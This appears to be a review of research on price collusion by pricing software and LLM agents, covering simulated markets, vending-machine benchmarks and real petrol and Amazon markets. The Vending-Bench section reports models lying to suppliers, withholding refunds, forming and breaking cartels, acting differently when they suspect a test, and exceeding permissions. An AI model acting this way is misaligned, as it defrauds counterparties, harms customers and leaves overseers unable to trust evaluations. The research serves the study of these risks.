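In the two-seller game at the monopoly price, G is about 0.074 and L is about 0.115. If the rival always notices a price cut, the threshold is 0.39, as before. It rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half of the cuts, and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Both sellers must meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

The experiments used copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines. Each agent received its cost, a discount factor, its own recent results and usually its rivals' prices, but not the demand formula. The discount factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones, for whom only the current round mattered. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran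 each of ten set-ups ten times, which took 2,235 hours of computing.

| Two sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
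| Large model against a smaller one | 1.78 | 21% |

Unequal patience and unequal data each cut the price rise by more than half. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without data settled at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise the price. The better-informed seller then began to undercut it and ended at 1.55.

The Q-learning programs changed their prices in a way that kept the language model from establishing a stable high price. Because prices never settled, the figures in those two rows are the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round, and the average customer may have paid a little more. Few shops are likely to run a basic Q-learning program. The result is better evidence about mixing two very different kinds of software than about mixing two language models.

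The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion one took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two equal models did, but the price was nearly the same. In the run described in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price, the smaller one learned to follow it, and the larger then lowered its price slightly to win more customers. A shop with better software may therefore find it easy to coordinate prices with a shop that has weaker software.

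Differences between sellers removed a smaller share of the price rise when the researchers repeated part of the work with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model. Two patient copies charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced the rise to 36%, and unequal data reduced it to 42%. Even the lower of these two prices, 2.00, was more than a monopolist would charge in that market. With only five runs of each set-up, the exact percentages are uncertain, but they give little support to the idea that differences between sellers restore competition by themselves.

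### More sellers

Economists have long expected collusion to get harder as the number of sellers grows, because each seller can win more customers by cutting its price and has more rivals to monitor. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three percentages against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so this makes the larger markets look more competitive than they were. The demand formula gives the right benchmark for each market.

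| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers did exactly as well as a monopolist. Four had about the same percentage rise as two, but they moved less of the way toward the monopoly price and took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two. Five had not settled after 1,000 rounds, but their lowest final price was still 15% above the competitive level. Adding sellers beyond the third seems to weaken collusion, but less than the published percentages suggest.

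It took fewer rivals to hold down the prices set by the simpler programs that Asker and his co-authors studied. When five sellers competed and the programs gave no weight to future profit, they showed little tendency to settle above the competitive price.

### When sellers run different models

In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, all the language-model agents belonged to one family. Lee tested what happens when rivals buy their models from different companies. He put Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash into the four-seller market in 11 combinations: four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four. He ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. The buyers' index is 0 when customers do as badly as under a monopoly and 1 when they do as well as under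 competition.

| Market | Collusion index | Price | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
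| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The GPT-only market had the lowest collusion index but the highest price, so its low index does not mean that customers got competitive prices. Its agents' prices stayed close together as they drifted upward, until the agents lost so many customers that profits fell below the competitive level.

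Mixing models did not reliably reduce the sellers' profits. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcome seemed to depend on which models took part. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices early on but had almost stopped adjusting them by round 30, and market prices then stayed roughly the same. Because Gemini started highest and stopped highest, adding it to a DeepSeek market left prices well above what DeepSeek sellers reached alone. Claude started lower, and competition with DeepSeek brought its price down further before it stopped adjusting.

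Only the fully mixed market, with one copy of each model, differed clearly from its same-model counterparts, and that difference is significant on only one of Lee's two tests after he corrects for making seven comparisons. Ten of the mixed market's 20 runs ended with profits near the competitive level, seven with profits partway to the monopoly level, and three with profits close to the monopoly level.

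Sellers that kept prices up gained less than the rivals that undercut them. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini met DeepSeek, for example, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, DeepSeek sellers got 87% of the possible gain from collusion and Gemini sellers got 59%. The owner of a Gemini seller would still have been much better off than under competition, so might accept a rival earning more.

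The arrangement also looks easy to undercut. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. If three sellers held the monopoly price and did not react, a fourth could earn nearly 80% more by cutting its price to 1.61. A person or a sharper agent might well try this, which is a good reason to doubt that such prices would last outside the laboratory.

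Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at its minimum. More careful models might find the profitable price cut, or they might better predict the harm a price war would do them. o3-mini competed harder than the older GPT-4o in Keystone's tests, but GPT-5-mini kept prices higher than the smaller DeepSeek model did, so existing results don't settle which would happen.

Pairs of models from different companies also colluded in a different kind of market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the goods between them, compared with what competing firms would do. Pairs of identical models scored 3.20 for Grok-4 Fast, 2.93 for GPT-5 Mini and 2.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mixed pairs scored 3.60, 3.13 and 2.93. Using two suppliers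 did not reduce collusion here, and the mixed pairs scored slightly higher on average.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers varied. An impatient seller gains from cutting its price regardless of how its rival responds later, and a seller that can't see its rivals' prices has trouble punishing them for undercutting. Both differences affect whether collusion is profitable. Two models from different companies, with the same goal and the same data, face the same incentives and differ only in their pricing behavior, such as their opening price and how soon they stop adjusting it. Some combinations of behavior produce higher prices than others. The studies mostly agree on the closest comparison, since Keppo and colleagues also found that swapping one language model for a smaller one left the price almost unchanged.

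The number of sellers matters too. In Lee's markets with two models, every seller faced one copy of itself. Only the market with all four models had a different model for every seller, and it had the lowest price. The pairs that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied also used different models, but each firm had just one rival to understand.

The choice of outcome may matter most. Lee's main comparison uses profit, which falls when sellers compete but also when they charge more than customers will pay. Simple averages of his price results look much better for the sceptics, at 2.08 in markets with one model and 1.72 in mixed markets. The buyers' index averages 0.17 and 0.55 respectively. Each model makes up a quarter of the sellers in both groups, so the gap does not come from a different selection of models, but it does come largely from GPT. The average price ended more than 0.30 above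 the monopoly level in 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, compared with 8 of 20 when GPT was paired with Gemini, 2 of 20 with DeepSeek and none with Claude. Without the markets that contain GPT, the average price is 1.90 in markets with one model and 1.82 in mixed markets.

Experiments with identical agents probably exaggerate how much buyers will pay in markets where several sellers differ in their aims and in what they can see. That is less reassuring for a town with two shops, or for a trade in which everyone has the same price data. Keppo and colleagues mention that data companies such as NielsenIQ sell more detailed price information to customers who pay more, which keeps firms' information unequal. If all the rivals bought the best version, one of the differences that lowered prices most would disappear. Even in mixed markets, Lee's average price of 1.72 is 29% above the competitive price.

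### What automated pricing could save

Buyers might accept some risk of collusion if automated pricing made goods cheaper or easier to get. Bagaria and colleagues argue that software that sets prices and tracks competitors can respond faster when supply or demand changes. A hotel with empty rooms tonight can cut its rate in time to fill them, and a grocer can mark down bread before it goes stale. Fewer goods go to waste, and some customers buy things they would otherwise have gone without.

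Better demand forecasts could also make collusion harder. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), in *Collusion by Algorithm*, point out that a seller gains most from undercutting its rivals when demand is high. If software can predict a busy week, every seller knows when undercutting would be most profitable. In the market with four sellers, if demand doubled for a week, the one-round gain from undercutting would double to about 0.31, but the loss from later punishment would not change. The threshold for δ would rise from 0.56 to 0.72. Colluding sellers might have to lower their agreed price that week to make undercutting less tempting.

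Demand forecasts probably do little to weaken collusion among sellers that change their prices often. By the same calculation, a seller with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would hold the monopoly price until predicted demand reached about fifteen times its normal level. Forecasts would weaken collusion more where it was already shaky, for instance because there were many sellers or rivals were slow to notice a price cut.

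Lower costs help buyers only if sellers pass them on. Suppose agents reduce each seller's cost per unit from 1 to 0.90. With four sellers, the competitive price falls from 1.33 to 1.23, so customers get nearly the whole saving. The monopoly price falls only from 2.05 to 2.03. The benefit to buyers therefore depends on how hard the sellers compete, which is what the sceptics and their opponents dispute.

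Some savings may not lower prices at first. A shop that no longer pays someone to set its prices still pays the same for each item it sells, so its most profitable price is unchanged. Prices would fall only once the lower overheads drew new shops into the market.

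## Whether training and instructions remove the behaviour

A developer that catches its model fixing prices can train the next version to refuse, and a shop can forbid price-fixing in its agent's instructions. If these remedies work, collusion and deceit will be temporary problems for buyers. But buyers will need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour if agents with a strong reason to make money keep colluding and deceiving. Andon Labs has produced much of the evidence on this by giving successive models the same simulated business to run.

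### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that misses this payment for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. Andon Labs made the suppliers difficult on purpose. Some quote absurd prices or switch the terms after a deal, and even reliable ones can go bankrupt. Customers can demand a refund at any time.

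The agent's instructions make its year-end bank balance the only measure of success. Every refund lowers its score, and a lie that gets a supplier to charge less raises it.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately. Customers almost always buy the cheapest drink, so a tiny price cut attracts nearly all of them. An agent that emails a rival to propose a minimum price is attempting explicit collusion, which is easier to identify than the tacit collusion found in most pricing experiments.

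### One model after another

Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, according to Futurism. Opus made its money partly by cheating. According to Claude World, it got 40% off from a supplier after claiming to buy over 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been ordering from competitors. It also cited cheaper quotes that it had never received, and its review of the year listed refunds it had not paid among its successes. In the Arena, it organised a price cartel. Inc. quotes a message in which it tried to recruit one rival by saying that another had already joined.

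Opus 4.7 earned more and behaved much the same. It received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded everyone and quoted only real prices to suppliers, and it still beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. However, it also took part in some price cartels.

The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lies to suppliers and no attempts to control competitors. The model still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. In one run it checked whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it turned down a cartel, it usually said that it might get into trouble, whereas older Claude models had more often said that collusion was wrong.

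Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization".

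Opus 5 went further, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model recognised price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, before moving toward similar arrangements. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, or about $1.42 per simulated year.

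Opus 5.5 stopped colluding altogether. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts about thirty occasions when the model considered collusion and rejected it. But the model kept refusing refunds and lying to suppliers. In one run, it asked a supplier for a price of $1.00 for a can of soda, was refused, and paid $1.35. It then told a second supplier that the first charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

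Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This fairly strict test probably misses some lies.

The table lists average balances from the single-player version. Andon Labs reports five runs per model on its leaderboard but six in its September post, so some averages could be based on either number.

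| Model | Runs | Average balance | Conduct in either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, paid no refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $7,524 | Honest with suppliers, paid refunds, joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | Under $7,343 | No lies found, some price-fixing |
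| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Under $7,343 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 or 6 | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 or 6 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, colluded in every Arena game |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 or 6 | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, no collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, no collusion |
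| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | $9,628 | Suspected that it was taking a test |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are upper limits, because both models finished outside the top ten and the tenth-place model had $7,343.

Opus 5.5 had the same opportunities to collude as Opus 5 and turned them down, so collusion does not seem to be a fixed trait of capable agents. But it faded in Opus 4.8 and came back in the next two models, so Anthropic had not removed it for good. Removing one kind of misconduct also left others in place. Training a model to refuse cartels may teach it that cartels are forbidden without teaching it to be honest in business.

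OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. Sol also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. In a simulated year, Sol earns 93% as much as Astra and costs $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra. Astra still earns about $380 more after fees, but a shop that wanted the most profit per dollar of fees would choose Sol.

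### Whether misconduct pays

If cheating reliably earned more, any training that rewarded profit would tend to bring it back. The single-player results don't show a clear link between lying and higher balances. Four models in the table told suppliers no lies that Andon Labs could find, and their final balances ranged from under $7,343 to $15,515. The balances of the models that did lie ranged from under $7,343 to $14,428. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest balance in September 2026, shows that an agent can do very well without lying.

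Opus 4.7 lied and earned much more than Opus 4.8, which was more honest, but most of the gap had nothing to do with honesty. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also left its machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs let it reason less, possibly because it then filled its memory more slowly and forgot less.

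Honesty could explain part of the gap. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and invented quotes may have helped. If a can of soda sells for $2.50, a lie that cuts its cost from $1.35 to $1.00 raises the profit on it from $1.15 to $1.50, or about 30%. But an agent can also get a low price by haggling patiently or finding a better supplier, and Andon Labs says the top models tend to do this. Inventing a quote would also be riskier in a real business, where a supplier might ask to see it.

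Withholding refunds seems less profitable. Opus 4.6 estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars over the year, a modest share of an $8,018 balance. A real shop that never paid refunds would probably lose more in bank disputes and lost customers than it saved.

Single-player balances can't show whether cartels pay, because there are no rivals to collude with. The Arena results bear on that.

| Arena games | Average balances | Collusion |
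|---|---|---|
| 5 with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Fable 5 finished last | Fable 5 started every cartel |
| 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 | Opus 5 took part in all six games |
| 4 with GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 | None |

The balances for the second group come from TechFeed. The most active colluder didn't finish first in either of the first two groups. The three sellers made about $26,600 in total when nobody colluded, compared with about $17,600 in the games where Opus 5 took part in cartels. This suggests that the cartels weren't worth much, but it doesn't prove that they lost money, because the sellers were different models and the newer ones may have been better at business.

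The likely reason is that members kept breaking their agreements. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes 65 cents a drink on a third of the sales. A seller that charges a cent less makes 64 cents a drink on nearly all of them, almost tripling its profit. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 kept one of its breaches from Kimi K3 for a week, while Kimi K3 lost sales to both of its cheaper rivals.

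Counting cartels therefore overstates the harm to customers, who gain when a member undercuts the agreed price. But this protection depends on customers buying from whichever seller is cheapest. Where customers are loyal to particular shops, undercutting wins fewer sales, so the agreement is easier to keep. Some agents also tried to enforce their deals. Opus 4.8 warned a rival to restore the agreed prices or lose a price war, and Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts on stock if they let it set their retail prices.

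### Few runs and suspicious agents

These results come from small samples. Opus 5 finished nearly $2,000 ahead of Opus 5.5, but the margin of error on Opus 5's average is also about $2,000, so the two may be equally good at the task. Andon Labs ran 24 more business simulations to check its finding about Fable 5. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

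The instructions are also harsher than most shops would use. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, the Arena prompt for at least one model, Claude Mythos Preview, threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. A manager would rarely tell an employee that only the bank balance matters, but some businesses set sales targets that come close to this. An agent also has no colleague to explain that such an instruction isn't meant literally.

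A bigger difficulty is that many of the models suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. Such suspicion might make agents behave worse in the benchmark than they would with real people, but it can also make them behave better if they think someone is grading their conduct.

Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper that describes the benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. The model's conduct in the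 benchmark would be weak evidence of how it treats customers it believes are real.

Developers' own tests face the same problem. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed points out that Andon Labs published the results with the broken truces and false quotes only days later. The two tests put the model in different situations, so both could be accurate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a model's awareness of being tested shaped one of its choices in 32% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, so a buyer can't tell how far to trust a clean audit.

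OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a more encouraging result from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The test did not involve selling, but its result is consistent with Astra's clean record in the vending simulation, and the two together are better evidence than either alone.

Observing agents in real businesses would settle the question of suspicion. The 15 businesses Andon Labs opened in November 2026 made too few sales in their first days to show how the agents treat unhappy customers or nearby competitors. In Project Vend, which involved real customers, the agent's main fault was being too generous.

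### Forbidding it in writing

A shop that can't retrain its model can still tell the agent not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in the market where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. They compared firms under no rules, firms whose instructions prohibited collusion, and firms that faced monitoring and penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models.

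The prohibition did not reliably improve the agents' behaviour. They were still trying to maximise profit, dividing the market was still profitable, and agents that did it faced no penalty. An agent can also divide a market without deciding to collude, by producing more of whatever has been selling well, so it may not recognise that the prohibition applies.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, got a better result with a warning. He repeated the two-seller pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues with the same two prompts but a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. He then added two sentences to the instructions, telling the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, although no regulator existed in that version. The table shows the results for the prompt that repeats the profit goal, including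 those for two stronger measures. Each row averages the last 50 of 300 rounds over seven runs.

| What Garra added | Average price | Share of the way from competitive to monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| A warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Deductions from profit | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

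The warning removed more than half of the price rise, and the effect persisted after 250 rounds without a penalty. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only seven runs with one model. A warning may work where a prohibition failed because it gives an agent whose goal is profit a reason to expect that high prices will cost it money. Opus 4.8 seems to have reasoned this way when it checked whether anyone would report it.

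The shop's own business advice affected prices more than the warning did. Under the other prompt, which mentions that undercutting sells more, prices averaged 1.40 without a warning, slightly below the competitive price. Switching prompts lowered the price by 0.33, about twice as much as the warning did. With the warning added, the average price under that prompt rose to 1.45, although this may well be chance. Firms have little reason to choose the prompt that earns them less. A regulator that wanted lower prices might get further by asking what firms tell their agents about competition than by requiring a standard warning.

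### Penalties that cost the agent money

The deductions in Garra's experiment copy a proposal from the economist Joseph Harrington's work on cartels. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine doesn't change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however high the price goes. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower it. Garra therefore reduced each seller's profit in every round by

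penalty = φ × X

Here φ is the chance that the regulator detects the overpricing. It starts at 2% and climbs once the average price over the last 25 rounds is more than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. It also jumps when prices rise suddenly. X is a running total of the seller's overcharges, with earlier ones shrinking by a tenth each round. The agents never saw this formula, only the lower profits it caused at some prices.

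Suppose both sellers hold the monopoly price of 1.93. Each earns 33.8 per 100 potential customers before the penalty. The detection chance settles at 66% and the running total at about 25, so the penalty is about 16 and each seller keeps 17.4, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. Because monopoly pricing is now less profitable than competitive pricing, an agent that simply follows its profits will move away from it.

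A smaller overcharge is still profitable, though. If both sellers charge 1.65, the chance of detection is only about 17%, the penalty is about 2, and each keeps roughly 26.9, which is more than it would earn by competing. The DeepSeek agents ended up at 1.51, lower than the penalty required. A more capable pair might find the higher price and stay there. Garra acknowledges that he chose reasonable settings and didn't search for the best ones. A stricter threshold would leave less room for profitable overcharging.

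Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a large effect from penalties that the agents did know about. Their system publishes a rulebook that lists what counts as a violation, which penalty follows and how a firm can regain good standing. One program looks for evidence of collusion in the firms' public results, and another applies the penalties and keeps a record that nobody can alter. Neither program changes what a firm decides to produce. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% (45 runs) to 5.6% (5 runs). The average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the 0-to-4 scale, so the firms often still divided the market to some degree.

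The two experiments suggest that penalties work on agents whether or not the agents have been told the rules, as long as the penalties lower the results the agents are set to improve. This is easy to arrange in a simulation but hard elsewhere. Garra's regulator could calculate the exact competitive price from the demand formula and the sellers' costs. A real regulator has neither, and might punish a shop that raised its prices because its rent went up. Real fines also tend to arrive years later, in one lump, and go to the company. They won't change the agent's behaviour unless the company changes its instructions or enters the fine in the accounts that the agent reads.

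A large online marketplace could come closer to meeting these conditions than a government can. It sees every seller's price as soon as it changes, and could move an overpriced product down the page within the hour. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, so it can't be assumed to keep them low.

The third seller in Garra's table lowered prices without any detection. It was a simple program that picked a random price near 1.47 each round and ignored the other sellers. Its presence reduced the competitive price for the two agents to 1.39, and they charged even less, 1.33. Garra warns that prices this low may reflect too much pressure on sellers, who could not sustain them for long if they had to pay rent and wages. The result mixes two effects, because any extra seller takes customers from the others, and this one may also have made it harder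 for the two agents to follow each other's prices. A regulator can't easily add a seller to every market where two agents charge too much, but it can stop existing sellers from keeping new ones out.

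## Whether pricing software has raised prices in real markets

Petrol stations, online sellers and landlords used software to set prices years before language models could, so economists have been able to study what real customers paid. The Competition and Markets Authority, in *AI and collusion* (2026), counts only "a few real-world, empirical studies" that support concern about collusion by algorithms. Lee, who reviewed much the same work seven months later, calls the evidence "substantial". Both descriptions are fair. The studies are few, and none concerns language-model agents, but most find that some customers paid more.

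### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change immediately to a public register, which passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Drivers can use the register to find cheap fuel nearby, and a station's software can use it to track rivals' prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices from 2016 to 2018 to study software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary with the same title that, according to its suppliers, the software trains on past prices, sales and costs, keeps learning from the results of its own prices, and usually runs without human intervention. That makes it closer to the Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments than to a language model.

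Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from each station's behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how big the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they looked for the week when it shifted most sharply. A shift in one measure could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts happened in mid-2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

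Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having more ambitious managers. To separate the software's effect from such differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, and used only this predicted adoption to estimate the effect. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology at all its stations, and its decision should have little to do with conditions on any one street. The researchers estimated that adoption raised the average station's margin (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%.

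A higher margin could come from weaker competition or from software that predicts demand better. Better predictions should help even a station with no rival nearby, so the researchers looked first at postcodes with a single station and then at postcodes with two. In the two-station postcodes, they compared cases where neither station, one station or both stations used pricing software.

| Stations in the postcode | Change in average margin | Change in average price |
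|---|---|---|
| One, which adopts | Not significant | Not significant |
| Two, one of which adopts | None | None |
| Two, both of which adopt | +3.2 cents a litre (38%) | +4 cents a litre |

A driver who filled a 50-litre tank where both stations had adopted pricing software would have paid about €2 more. The highest prices at lone stations fell after adoption, so some drivers may have benefited.

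Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. This fits the idea that the programs had to learn to keep prices high. But a Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a year at ten price changes a day has only 3,650. Training on past prices may have given the German software a head start. The delay also limits the evidence. Most stations seem to have adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months of higher margins for a typical pair.

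Once both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. In the theory of tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to match price cuts quickly. But a program that matches price cuts without having learned any strategy would respond in the same way.

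The estimated effect has changed between versions of the study. In Assad's 2020 draft, margins rose 28% where both stations adopted the software. The final version uses four measures of behaviour to identify adopters, including how a station reacts to oil prices and local weather, and classifies only about 20% of stations as adopters. Clark and Ershov report that in this version margins rose roughly 15% for adopters overall and almost 40% in areas with two or three stations, all of which adopted. MSI (2024), which hosted a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for the same areas. The published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), retains the main result that margins in small markets rise only if every station adopts.

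A more serious weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from the same price records they used to measure its effect. If two neighbouring stations began to compete differently for some other reason, both could look like adopters. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the two stations in a pair used the same program. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If both stations in most pairs bought it, the result may reflect a common pricing algorithm more than separate programs learning to collude.

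Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew which software each Swedish station used and when, so he didn't have to infer adoption. From 2021 to 2023 only a handful used AI. Their margins were on average somewhat lower than before, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German result, because with so few adopters an AI station would rarely have faced another one, and in Germany a single adopter gained nothing either. Most large Swedish chains used simpler, rule-based software, which responded to price cuts faster than people did in areas with two stations.

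### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use repricers, programs that adjust a price when rivals change theirs. A typical rule might keep the price one cent below the cheapest competitor's, but never below a set minimum. The seller or the software company writes the rule, and the program doesn't need to learn anything.

If two sellers both use that rule, they undercut each other until one reaches its minimum price. Repricers therefore benefited buyers at first. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that firms that started using a repricer cut their prices by 16.93%, and that market prices fell by 9.67%.

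Companies that sell repricers then developed "resetting" strategies to stop these price wars. These strategies regularly raise a seller's price well above the current level. A rival whose program stays one cent below the cheapest competitor then raises its price too, and the undercutting starts again from the higher price. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%.

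If both changes happened to the same product, automation would first lower a market price of $100 to about $90, and the price would then rise to about $101. However, the two estimates come from different events and may not apply to the same products.

Such price cycles were still fairly rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer. His model predicts that they could become much more common if the available repricers stay the same, and that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price. Bramante tested commercial repricers by putting a custom-made one on an online marketplace, and found that they were often less sophisticated than expected. Simple programs could still behave collusively under some conditions.

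### Faster software without collusion

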